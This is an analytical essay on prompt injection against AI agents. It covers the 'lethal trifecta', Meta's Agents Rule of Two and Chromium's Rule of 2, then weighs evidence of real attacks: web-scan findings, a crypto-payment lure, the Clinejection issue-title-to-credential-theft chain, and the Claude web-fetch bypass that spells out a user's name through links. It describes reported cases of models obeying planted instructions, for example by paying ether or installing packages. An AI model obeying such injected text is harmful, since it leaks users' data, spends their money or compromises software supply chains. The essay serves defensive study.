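The phrase spread quickly. DevClass quoted it in its report on the GitHub attack, *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*. On 22 September 2025 The Economist published "Why AI systems might never be secure", with the trifecta in the subtitle. Willison (2025), whom the newspaper had interviewed, called the article the clearest explanation he had seen in a mainstream publication. In it, he said that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars this way, and worried that people might not take the risk seriously until somebody did.

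Willison much less liked The Economist's next article, published within the week. *Large Language Models and how to stop AI’s ‘lethal trifecta’* compares AI developers with Victorian engineers, who could not trust their iron and so built bridges stronger than necessary. It recommends safety margins, such as using a more capable model than the task needs or limiting how many outside queries a model accepts. Willison objected that if one attack in a hundred works, an attacker will find it, and that only removing one of the trifecta's conditions reliably prevents the theft. I think he is right about attacks that can be tried repeatedly, because an attacker looks for the weak spot, whereas bad iron fails by chance. But the article also advises against giving a model more secrets than it needs, which limits the loss if an attack succeeds.

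Security companies and suppliers also adopted the phrase, though not always with Willison's meaning. HiddenLayer's *The Lethal Trifecta and How to Defend Against It* applies it to large companies' systems and includes unauthorized messages and other actions among the results, whereas Willison's version covers only theft. Supabase credited him but restated the three conditions as a model that understands language, the ability to call tools, and access to private data, which leaves out untrusted content and external communication. Under Supabase's definition, almost any agent with private data has the trifecta, and read-only mode removes none of the three conditions.

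Krohn misattributed the name to The Economist in the podcast episode *The “Lethal Trifecta”*. Similar rules include Meta's Agents Rule of Two and an older one for the Chromium browser project. Since 2019, Chromium's developers have tried never to combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges in the same piece of code.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a post with test results for auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user approves or blocks its coding agent's actions. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called the post "defeating the lethal trifecta". However, an agent in auto mode can still meet all three of Willison's conditions, and the classifier is one more filter that has to detect an attack to stop it.

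## What does the trifecta leave out?

The trifecta covers only data theft, not other harmful actions such as erasing a customer database, paying a false invoice or opening somebody's windows. Suppose an agent reads complaints from the public and can edit a company's customer records, but can't send anything out. It meets only two of Willison's three conditions, so a developer who checked nothing else would approve it, even though a single complaint containing malicious instructions could make it erase the records.

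According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), an injection that does real harm must either send private data somewhere it should not go or trigger an action the agent had no authority to take. These two categories leave out cases where an agent misuses authority it does have. The shopping agent that ordered two sets of tattoos, for example, had its user's permission to buy things.

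Some writers broaden the term to cover this gap. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, includes acting on external services in the third condition. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, at first did much the same, but then restored Willison's wording, partly because he had checked with Willison, and discussed external actions separately.

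### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

On 31 October 2025 Meta published a rule with wider conditions. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), until research finds a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

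Changing state means altering something, for example by deleting a record, placing an order or turning on a boiler. Meta also widened the condition about private data to include sensitive systems. Under Meta's version, the complaints agent has all three properties, because strangers write the complaints, the customer database is a sensitive system, and editing it changes state.

If a task needs all three, the agent must either start a new session with a fresh context or work under supervision, meaning a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

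The limit applies per session because an attacker's text can influence the model only while that text is in the context. An agent can read web pages in one session and the user's mail in the next. If nothing carries over, the pages can't affect what the agent does with the mail.

Meta also lets an agent change its properties during a session. It can start by browsing the internet without access to anything sensitive, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because the text from the internet stays in the context. Meta's example mentions only communication, but by Meta's definition the agent would also have to lose the ability to change anything in those systems.

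*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) applies the rule more strictly. Let U stand for untrusted input, S for sensitive data and X for a channel that communicates externally or changes state. The system keeps a set Π of every property the session has ever had. If the agent requests something with properties R, the system refuses when

{U, S, X} ⊆ Π ∪ R

A property stays in Π even after the agent loses the tool that introduced it. This system would therefore block Meta's one-way switch, even though the switch prevents theft if communication stays off. In return, developers don't have to work out which sequences of events are safe.

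### Email-Bot, three ways

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarizes new mail, searches older messages and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. Meta suggests three ways to prevent this, each of which removes one property. Rebholz (2025) objects to all three in *AI Systems Have Porous Boundaries*. He writes for Evoke, which has its own security product to promote.

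| Property taken away | Meta's method | Rebholz's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Email-Bot reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | Attackers take over real accounts and write to the owner's contacts |
| Sensitive access | Email-Bot has no sensitive data or systems, for instance because it runs in a test environment | It can do less for the user |
| Changing state or communicating | Email-Bot sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The user has to catch the attack, "which we know fails" |

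Rebholz is right about trustworthy senders. A friend's message can carry an attack even if nobody has taken over her account, because people often forward messages that strangers wrote. He objects to drafts but ignores Meta's alternative, a list of trusted recipients, which requires no checking by the user. But that list may not stop one of the attacks Meta describes, a phishing message to the victim's friends, because those friends are likely to be on it.

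In Meta's other examples, the restrictions often narrow a property without removing it. A travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's personal details must ask the user to confirm every booking or payment, and it can open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it composed itself. A research assistant can fill in forms on any site, but only in a sandboxed browser where the user isn't signed in to anything. A coding agent with access to a company's live systems reads only material whose authorship the company can trace. A commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) welcomes the restrictions on the travel and research assistants but doubts that tracing authorship would work, since most code changes carry no signature.

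Meta acknowledges that the rule is not enough alone. The rule does not address an agent's own mistakes, spam or false statements in an answer. A design that follows the rule can still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it. Developers should therefore keep their other precautions, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs.

Meta also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as background work where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective, so it is researching oversight agents that could approve actions instead. This weakens Meta's claim that following the rule reduces the severity of the risks "deterministically", because an attacker may be able to fool an overseer that is itself a language model.

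### The browser rule behind it

Meta based its rule partly on an older one from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison did not mention Chromium's rule when he named the trifecta, and may not have known of it. In *Chromium Docs*, Willison (2025) credits Alex Russell with pointing out the similarity that August.

Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* mainly addresses memory corruption. In an unsafe language such as C++, a coding mistake can let a malformed file overwrite parts of the program's memory, which an attacker can use to take control. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs were obviously due to memory corruption. The rule therefore allows code to have at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe language and high privilege.

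When a browser displays an image from an unknown site, the C++ code that decodes the image can run in a sandboxed process with few privileges. That process then passes a plain grid of pixels to a more powerful part of the browser. Alternatively, developers can write the decoder in a memory-safe language such as Rust.

In an agent, the model takes the place of the unsafe language in Chromium's rule, because it may treat any text it reads as an instruction. Developers can replace an unsafe language with Rust, but they have no equivalent replacement for the model. Every agent therefore already has one of the rule's three properties and could add either strangers' text or high privilege, but not both. Meta's rule is more permissive because it divides privilege into access and the power to act, and lets an agent that reads strangers' text keep one of them.

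Chromium's experience also shows the drawbacks of such a rule. Chrome's security team generally refuses new code with all three properties, and the project acknowledges that this keeps developers from shipping some features. Chromium makes exceptions for a few components and still has older code that breaks the rule. On Windows, for example, the C++ code that handles network traffic reads data from anyone but does not run in a sandbox by default. People who add MCP servers to an assistant at home have no security team to refuse a bad combination.

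### Harm without private data

On 2 November, Willison (2025) wrote in *New prompt injection papers* that Meta's rule neatly solved the one problem with the trifecta by adding "changing state". He considered the rule the best practical advice available to people building agents, since no defense against injection was reliable.

Willison then noticed a fault in Meta's diagram, which showed the three properties as overlapping circles and labelled the overlap of any two "safe". An agent that reads strangers' text and can change state may do harm even without access to private data or systems. He saw that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

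Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the access condition covers any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without such access can freely write to and communicate with other systems, but not those that matter to its user's security. It might run in a tight sandbox, for example. Meta changed the label "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what counts as "sensitive". A system is sensitive if an attacker could seriously hurt the user by changing it, so a single tool for editing that system gives the agent both sensitive access and the power to change state. Under the rule, the developer must then keep strangers' text away from the agent or supervise it, which is close to what Chromium's logic would require.

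The reply also covers only harm to the agent's user. The Remoteli.io bot held no private data beyond its own short instructions, but strangers made it publish threats against the US president. Meta's research assistant can submit forms to any website, so an attacker might use it to send spam to people who don't use it. Meta lists spam among the problems the rule does not solve.

### When the same email is private and untrusted

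One question raised in the commentary on Meta's rule is how an agent is supposed to distinguish spam, which is untrusted, from private emails, which are sensitive. Many messages are both, such as an email from the user's doctor, which is sensitive because it concerns the user's health and untrusted because somebody else wrote it. It is just as unclear what counts as "external", because an attacker who worked at a company could target Slack AI with a post inside the company's own workspace.

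These properties are also matters of degree. Chromium calls high privilege "a relative term", with the computer's firmware and the core of its operating system near the top and sandboxed processes near the bottom. A developer could also rate sensitivity and trust on scales. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares eight papers on labelling data by trust, notes that labels with only two values lose information that finer rules need. But two-value labels are easy to reason about, which helps when a team has to decide whether to release a product.

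A yes-or-no answer is less arbitrary if the developer asks whether a particular attacker could write something the agent will read, or read something the agent writes. For Slack AI, the answers are different for a colleague than for an outsider without an account. The developer still has to judge how much harm a leak would do, because neither the trifecta nor Meta's rule distinguishes a seat preference from a password.

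### Memory outlasts the session

A new session starts with a fresh context, but many agents keep notes and files between sessions. Suppose an agent researches a topic on the web on Monday and saves notes, without access to anything sensitive. On Tuesday, in a new session, it reads the user's documents and sends email for her, but opens nothing written by a stranger. Each session seems to have only two of the trifecta's three properties. But if one of Monday's web pages planted a note, as in the memory attacks on Copilot, Tuesday's session has all three as soon as the agent loads that note.

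The commentary's author guesses that "change state" doesn't include changes to the agent's own stored state, but considers the question crucial for agents with a lasting scratch pad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Patlan and colleagues that agents can be more vulnerable to planted memories than to direct injections, because they treat old entries as established context.

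Files can carry an attack too. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) studies skills, which are add-ons that give an agent instructions for particular jobs. One malicious skill has the agent save false information in a file, and another makes the agent rely on that file in a later session. In one example, the agent writes answers for customers that falsely report a problem as resolved. But the attacker controls a skill in both sessions, which is much more control than an email or web page gives, so these attacks don't show that a poisoned file would be enough by itself.

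The test in *MemHarmBench* (2026) is closer to the Monday and Tuesday example. In the later session, the agent receives a legitimate task without the attacker's original text. The benchmark scores the saving of an injected rule separately from its later use, as Pulipaka and colleagues do.

Meta's rule can handle these attacks if the developer treats memory as untrustworthy input unless its origin is known, but it is difficult to do this and keep the memory useful. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* avoids the problem by assuming that the agent discards its memory when the session ends. *AgentKernel* (2026) considers marking everything saved from a session as untrusted if any of it came from an untrusted source. This misses no untrusted content, but a single excerpt from the web makes most of the session's memory inaccessible. AgentKernel instead labels each item separately. An attacker could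 still blur the boundaries between sources and cause a wrong label, so AgentKernel also restricts the agent's actions.

### Jobs that need all three properties

Bowley points out that the agents people hope will replace workers need everything the trifecta warns about, as well as the power to act. His examples are a finance assistant that reads invoices, checks suppliers' websites and makes payments; a support agent that reads customers' emails and issues refunds; and a server agent that searches the web for known vulnerabilities and changes the settings on a company's servers. In his safer versions, the finance assistant only drafts payments, the support agent only suggests refunds, and the server agent works in a sandbox. He concludes that fully autonomous agents don't look safe to build until someone learns to contain the trifecta.

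That is a serious limit on agents, but it does not show that the trifecta or Meta's rule is wrong, because demand for an agent does not make it safer. Meta's answer is supervision, which depends on the supervisor's attention. In an Anthropic test that Willison discusses, most people approved a clearly dangerous command.

Another answer is to make actions easier to undo. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that run on a company's servers, grants permissions for each task instead of for the product as a whole. Where possible, the agent submits its changes as proposals that people can review and later reverse. This would help with Bowley's server agent, because the company could restore the old settings. It would help much less with payments, since a thief may have moved the money before anyone notices, and not at all with stolen data.

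### Safety margins and attackers

In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison mostly agrees with The Economist that software built on language models needs safety margins because the models behave unpredictably. He objects only to relying on those margins against attackers, who will look for the one attempt in a hundred that works.

The difference comes down to who chooses the input. Let f(x) be the chance that an agent does something harmful when it reads input x, and let p(x) be how often x occurs in ordinary use. The risk of an accident is the average

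Σ p(x) f(x)

An attacker can choose the input, so the chance of success is that of the most effective input they can find. A better model or an additional check may make the average success rate tiny and still leave a few inputs that almost always work. If two checks each miss one accident in a hundred and their errors are independent, both will miss only one accident in 10,000, but an attacker can search for text that gets past both.

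The Economist's argument therefore works well for accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong file. Willison drew a similar distinction in August 2026 when discussing the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode. He accepted that the classifier was better than constant requests for approval, but he worries more about injection than accidental damage.

Willison's argument holds when an attacker can make many attempts with little effort. The attacker can spread these attempts across many people. If a malicious email works on one assistant in a hundred and the attacker sends it to 10,000 people, he can expect about 100 victims without improving the email.

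Safety margins can still help when failed attempts expose the attacker. OpenAI can watch its whole user base for new kinds of attack, and Willison liked this because a new attack should then work only briefly. But he worries that "defense in depth", or using several layers of protection, can create a false sense of security if each layer only makes an attack harder.

Defensive layers are more dependable when they enforce fixed rules that the attacker's wording can't change. The SearchLeak attack needed three separate flaws, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it, however persuasive the attacker's text was.

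Limiting the possible loss also works whatever the attacker writes. In November 2025 PromptArmor showed that a web page could make Antigravity, Google's coding tool, steal a programmer's cloud credentials. Willison advised giving coding agents only credentials for accounts outside the live system, with strict spending limits. This is the kind of safety margin The Economist had in mind, because it limits the loss if a theft succeeds.

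## Have real attackers used prompt injection against agents?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, mostly against their own accounts. Other people have also put malicious instructions on the web. In February 2026, an unknown attacker published an unauthorized release of a popular coding tool, probably after gaining access through prompt injection. None of the cases below has a documented financial loss.

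Reports on this subject often run together four levels of evidence:

- Demonstration: researchers show that an attack works on a system they control or an account of their own.
- Malicious text in the wild: somebody has put instructions where other people's agents may read them. Perhaps no agent ever obeyed.
- Confirmed compromise: an attacker got into a real system without permission, and injected text helped.
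- Measured loss: somebody has put a figure on the harm and traced it to the injection.

A case in which an agent exceeds its permissions without any injected text doesn't belong on this scale.

Demonstrations are easy to confuse with real attacks. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* begins by calling indirect injection a "field-deployed threat", but then describes a laboratory demonstration on a summarizer with no safeguards. EchoLeak and ReLeak are also demonstrations, and no real attacker is known to have used either.

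### Ten pages found by Forcepoint

In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint published ten injections from live websites. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes what each was for:

| Aim of the text | Pages |
|---|---|
| Send money: $5,000 through PayPal on one page, a donation through Stripe on the other | 2 |
| Steal an API key | 1 |
| Delete files, apparently backups | 1 |
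| Open a site's administration page | 1 |
| Promote the site or its author | 2 |
| Make the assistant refuse to discuss the page | 2 |
| Change the assistant's output, perhaps as a test | 1 |

The first five could do real damage if an agent with the right tools obeyed them. The other five are commercial, protective or close to pranks. One tells the assistant to recommend the author's consulting services and mention cows repeatedly. Another cites copyright to forbid the assistant from answering questions, and suggests a poem about corn instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* also describes several of them as "fairly innocuous".

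Even some of the serious examples are doubtful. The text that asks for an API key also tells the assistant not to reveal "the flag", which is what hacking contests call the secret a player has to find, so the page may be part of a puzzle. The PayPal text is harder to dismiss. It gives the amount, the link and the buttons to press, which Sewani takes as a sign that its author meant it for immediate use. These details show what the author wanted, but nothing indicates that an agent ever paid.

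Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but his evidence is the pages' code, and he documents no agent that obeyed the instructions. Forcepoint found the ten pages by searching for phrases such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Sewani doesn't report how many pages Forcepoint searched, so the ten pages show that such text exists but not how common it is.

### Scans of billions of pages

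The same week, Google published a larger search of Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers searched for known phrases, used Gemini to classify each match by purpose, and checked the results by hand. Many of the early matches were articles about prompt injection.

The prompt injections Google found were mostly pranks, advice to AI summarizers, search-engine tricks and attempts to keep AI systems away. One page sent AI systems to a second page that never finished loading. A small number of injections sought data, and the example Google published was a website author's experiment. Others tried to delete the user's files, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. Google saw little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

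Google reported that malicious prompt injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, do give numbers. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's archive for October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Reviewing the matches left 9,676 pages with real injections, or about one page in 124,000. With extra material from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan computers connected to the internet, the total came to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. They sorted these by purpose, and some have more than one:

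| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's work, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 attempts at theft targeted a system prompt, and the other four targeted other secrets. Another 157 injections, classified as disruption, contained commands such as "delete a database". Forty-eight injections promoted job candidates, so the recruiter's problem from the first section also occurs in practice.

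Site owners wrote 81 percent of the injections in the Common Crawl material, while comments and other user posts accounted for under 2 percent. An attack like Brave's on Comet, which started from a Reddit comment, would be in that smaller group. However, Common Crawl leaves out most social media, where strangers' comments are most common.

Shared wording across websites is weak evidence of an organized attacker, because website owners evidently copy injections from each other. In the larger scan, 54 templates account for 95 percent of all injections, and the most common one is only a request for random numbers. Forcepoint's Sewani suspected "organized tooling" after finding similar wording on several domains. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compared his report with Google's and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

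Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections work in 5,200 trials with 13 models summarizing web pages. Smaller models followed the injections in up to 8 percent of trials when they received a page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. The models only wrote summaries, so the trials don't show what an agent with tools would do.

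All these searches look for phrases that clearly indicate an injection, but the most successful demonstrations avoided such phrases. EchoLeak's email never mentioned an AI, and the page that led Claude to install malware looked like a request to run a support tool, so neither would match most lists of suspicious phrases. The scans are therefore best at finding clumsy attacks. They also can't find any attack sent by email or placed in a private document.

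### Scams written for machines

Two cases look more like the work of criminals. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looks for injections in data its own systems collect, which isn't a random sample of the web. Its *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes a page that sold "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve the page. The page's author used invisible text, several languages and various encodings, and labelled some of the methods in the code.

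Unit 42 calls this the first reported injection of its kind and says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack getting past a working ad reviewer. The page was clearly part of a scam, but the scammer may have gained nothing from the injection.

In the other case, which is closer to theft, websites tried to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. The security company Zscaler found the sites, and Mascellino (2026) reported on them in July in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, one site pretended to offer a code library and was full of hidden search terms to raise its position in search results. Text placed off the edge of the screen gave agents step-by-step instructions for paying a licence fee of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars at most. Zscaler suspects that the site's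 author kept the fee low to stay within agents' spending limits.

Zscaler tested the injected text in a sandbox on an agent with a browser and a payment tool, running the agent with 26 models. The agent made the payment with four of them: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The text could therefore work on an agent that has permission to spend money.

The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount on the site. Even a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent sent it, because the visible part of the page also asked human visitors for money. To confirm that, an investigator would need the agent's records.

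### Clinejection

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose maker celebrated five million installations. Its code is on GitHub, where anyone can file an issue. On 21 December 2025, the maintainers added an automated job in which Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. Claude could also run commands on the machine hosting the job. In Cline's *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) concedes that this effectively let every GitHub user run commands on that machine.

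Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days and later described it in *Clinejection*. The job inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. In a copy of the project, Khan tried a title that looked like an error message, with a note that a helper package was needed. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every test. Installation immediately started a program inside the package, before Claude could inspect it.

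At first sight this would not gain an attacker much, because the job could read Cline's code but not change it. Khan worked out how to get from there to Cline's users:

1. An issue title makes Claude run the attacker's program.
2. The program fills the project's cache, a store of files that its automated jobs share, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub makes room by deleting the older, legitimate files.
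3. The program puts altered files in the cache under the names that another job expects. This is the job that publishes a test version of Cline every night.
4. The nightly job loads the altered files, which run the attacker's code. The job holds Cline's publishing credentials, so the attacker can copy them.
5. The attacker uses a stolen credential to publish a release. The nightly credentials also work for ordinary releases.

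Only the first step of the attack is prompt injection, and the rest is conventional hacking, for which Khan had published a tool called Cacheract. He also had to find the shared cache, which the maintainers had overlooked and which connected a job that read strangers' text to one that held secrets.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company, without getting a proper answer. He made the flaw public on 9 February. Cline removed the job within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry programmers use to install Cline's command-line version. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline told him it had revoked them all.

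At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release left the main program unchanged and added only a script that installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later. By then, users had downloaded it about 4,000 times, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog.

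Cline's investigation found no malicious code and no access to user data. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, a software security company, considered the impact low because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service (The Hacker News, 2026). But the attacker could have used the same token to publish malware.

It is not certain how the attacker got the token. The grith.ai post reports as fact that he injected instructions through an issue title, but Rizwan explains only what an attacker "could" do by that route and shows no malicious title. Khan calls it the most obvious route but writes that it is unclear whether the attacker used it.

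The circumstantial evidence for prompt injection is fairly strong. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, with traces typical of Cacheract. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a timeline based partly on a public archive of GitHub activity, lists a suspected attacker's account named "glthub-actions", with an "l" in place of the first "i". The account opened and closed several test issues on 31 January, the day the failures began. The theft of the token and the unauthorized release are confirmed, and the attacker probably got in through prompt injection.

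### Tools for sale

In August 2026 several outlets reported that criminals were building tools for indirect injection (e.g. Underhill, 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*). The evidence comes from a July report by the security company Proofpoint, so the articles aren't independent findings. Proofpoint's researchers had watched closed criminal forums, where sellers were already advertising such tools. The researchers called the methods "still experimental" but no longer hypothetical.

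Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, adds that sellers were refining the tools and offering them by subscription. Cybersecurity Dive reported a price of $150 a month for prompts hidden in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. Researchers had demonstrated attacks on ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini through the same channels.

An advertisement on a criminal forum shows that the seller expects to find buyers, but not that the tool works, because sellers there have good reason to exaggerate. If the tools do work, they matter mostly because buyers no longer need the patience to find wording that gets past a particular assistant.

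Another company, Bitsight, followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and MCP rose by 67 percent. Because that figure combines three subjects, mentions of injection alone could have grown much less or much more. Jailbreaking was still the most popular AI topic.

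### From text to losses

Here is how the cases fall on the scale:

| Case | Level of evidence | What is missing for the next level |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, ReLeak and the email summarizer | Demonstration | An attacker who used the method |
| The ten pages from Forcepoint and the web scans | Text in the wild, much of it not malicious | An agent that obeyed |
| The page aimed at ad reviewers | Malicious text in the wild | An approval obtained by the injection |
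| The false code library | Malicious text in the wild; four models paid in a sandbox | A payment by a victim's agent |
| Tools sold on forums | Advertisements, which fall outside the four levels | A use of the tools |
| Clinejection | Confirmed compromise, with injection as the probable way in | A figure for the harm |

The instructions that companies hid in "Summarize with AI" buttons are also examples of injection text found in the wild. They show that businesses will use prompt injection for advertising, but not how many customers the companies gained from it.

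Clinejection surely caused some loss, if only the hours that Cline's staff and users spent cleaning up, but Rizwan doesn't estimate it. The wallet in the Zscaler case is the closest evidence of a financial loss, but nothing links its payments to an agent. None of these later cases contradicts Willison's September 2025 remark that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars this way.

### Why the record may be thin

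A case becomes public only if an attack succeeds, somebody notices it and recognizes the injection, and somebody then talks about it. If N is the number of attacks, and s, d and p are the shares that get through each of these stages, the expected number of public cases is

N × s × d × p

The number of public cases alone doesn't show how many attacks were attempted or succeeded. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, 5 percent succeed, victims recognize a tenth of the successful attacks, and a fifth of those victims go public. One successful attack becomes public and 49 do not. Twenty attempts with the same success rate would also produce one public case if victims recognized and disclosed every successful attack. Judging each stage, from attempt to disclosure, requires other evidence.

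There is decent evidence that serious attempts are few, at least on the public web. Two large scans found hardly any attempts to steal data. Google's explanation is that injection was not worth the effort, because it was difficult and even a hijacked model often failed to carry out the harmful action reliably. Attackers also have easier methods, such as getting programmers to install malware directly. In a campaign called FakeGit, criminals set up roughly 7,600 fraudulent GitHub projects to spread ordinary malware, and more than 800 of these posed as MCP servers or add-ons for agents. Google expects injection to become more attractive as agents grow more capable and attackers automate their own work.

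Detection is also probably poor. A successful injection may leave only a broken image or a purchase that looks like the user's. Unit 42 rates attacks by the attacker's intent, partly because defenders can rarely tell which ones succeed.

Clinejection shows how such an attack can go unnoticed. Cline's nightly job had been failing suspiciously since the end of January, but Khan, an outsider, drew attention to the failures. Cline then checked its past releases, found no unauthorized ones, and told him that no action was needed, even though the stolen token still worked. The theft became undeniable only when the attacker published a release. Khan could examine the failures only because Cline develops its software in public. If the same thing happened in a company's private project, and the attacker read the code without publishing anything, an outsider would have nothing to find.

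The explanation that victims stay silent is the hardest to test. A company that lost customer data through an assistant might publicly describe the incident as a stolen password or a data breach without mentioning the injected text, which it might not know about. But no public case shows a victim recognizing an injection and hiding it, so for now this explanation remains a plausible guess.

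## How do designers block the way out, and did the trifecta lead them to it?

A successful injection often leaves little trace, so a defense that depends on detecting it will sometimes fail. Many designers therefore assume some attacks will get through and try to stop the stolen data from leaving.

External communication is usually the trifecta condition an assistant can most easily do without, because it needs the other two for most of its work. For example, a mail assistant can summarize mail just as well without loading pictures from unknown websites. Ordinary code can also enforce such a limit with a fixed rule about addresses, and the attacker's wording can't change that rule.

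But some agents are of little use if they can't communicate with the outside world. In June 2025 Cato Networks described an attack through the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes software for handling support tickets. The server could read a company's private data, read tickets from the public and post replies to them, so a malicious ticket could make an agent put internal data into its reply. Willison suggested that a person approve any reply an attacker might see. Coding agents also need a network to install libraries, and research agents need the web. Their designers have to restrict outside communication instead of blocking it, and attackers look for ways to send data out through the channels that remain.

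### Images and links

Vendors first tried to block images that load automatically, a route Johann Rehberger had reported to Microsoft and OpenAI in the spring of 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft used a content security policy to stop Bing Chat from loading images in May of that year. OpenAI added its check on addresses in December but did not explain what made an address safe. Rehberger found several ways around the check and presented some of them in 2024.

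ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps also lacked the check at one point. Rehberger thinks this kind of gap will recur, because every developer who adds a feature has to know that the protection exists and remember to use it.

A single overlooked image can leak whole files. Willison pointed out in May 2026 that the messages Copilot Cowork sent to the user's own inbox could load outside images, and that OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without signing in. Such a link is short enough to fit in an image's address, so loading the image can send the link to an outsider, who can then download the file.

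### Claude's web fetch rule

In September 2025, Willison (2025) reported on a new tool that let developers have Claude read web pages and PDF files. Anthropic had given the tool an unusual restriction: Claude may not open an address that it has composed itself. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, an address must already have appeared in the conversation, in one of these places:

- a message from the user;
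- the result of a tool that the developer's own software runs;
- the result of an earlier web search or page fetch.

A malicious page might tell Claude to add a customer's name to the attacker's web address and open the result. The combined address has never appeared in the conversation, so the software blocks it whether or not the request looks suspicious.

Willison liked this but saw a gap. Many developers paste emails or documents into the user's message before sending it to the model, so an attacker's address in a pasted email counts as one the user supplied. The attacker wrote the address before knowing the secret, so a single fixed address can't leak much, but several can leak more because the model's choice among them can reveal information about the secret.

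Anthropic warned from the start that some risk remained, and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted settings or with data that isn't sensitive. Developers can also restrict it to an allowlist of domains or cap the number of pages it opens, which is unlimited by default. Allowlists need care because a letter from another alphabet can make a hostile domain look like a permitted one.

### Spelling out a name with links

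Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes how Ayush Paul got around the rule in Claude's chat product. Paul built a website where each page had a link for every letter of the alphabet, and each link led to another such page. Text on the site persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. The rule allowed this because Claude found each address on a page it had already fetched. The site's server recorded which links Claude chose.

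Paul obtained the user's name, employer and home city, which Claude remembered from earlier conversations. The site showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who opened the same page would not have seen them.

A short calculation shows how much such choices can reveal. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a page offers k links, one choice reveals at most

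log₂ k

bits. With 26 links that is 4.7 bits. A series of n choices reveals at most n × log₂ k bits, so ten choices can reveal 47 bits, enough to pick out any one of about 141 trillion strings of ten letters. The real figure for names is lower because some letters are much more common than others.

Paul's pages had 27 links, including one for a hyphen, according to *The Read-Only Lie*, a personal blog post that dyb drafted with AI assistance. The post estimates that the attack took roughly 30 requests, which could carry about 143 bits, or 18 bytes. That is far too little for a document but enough for a few personal details or a short password.

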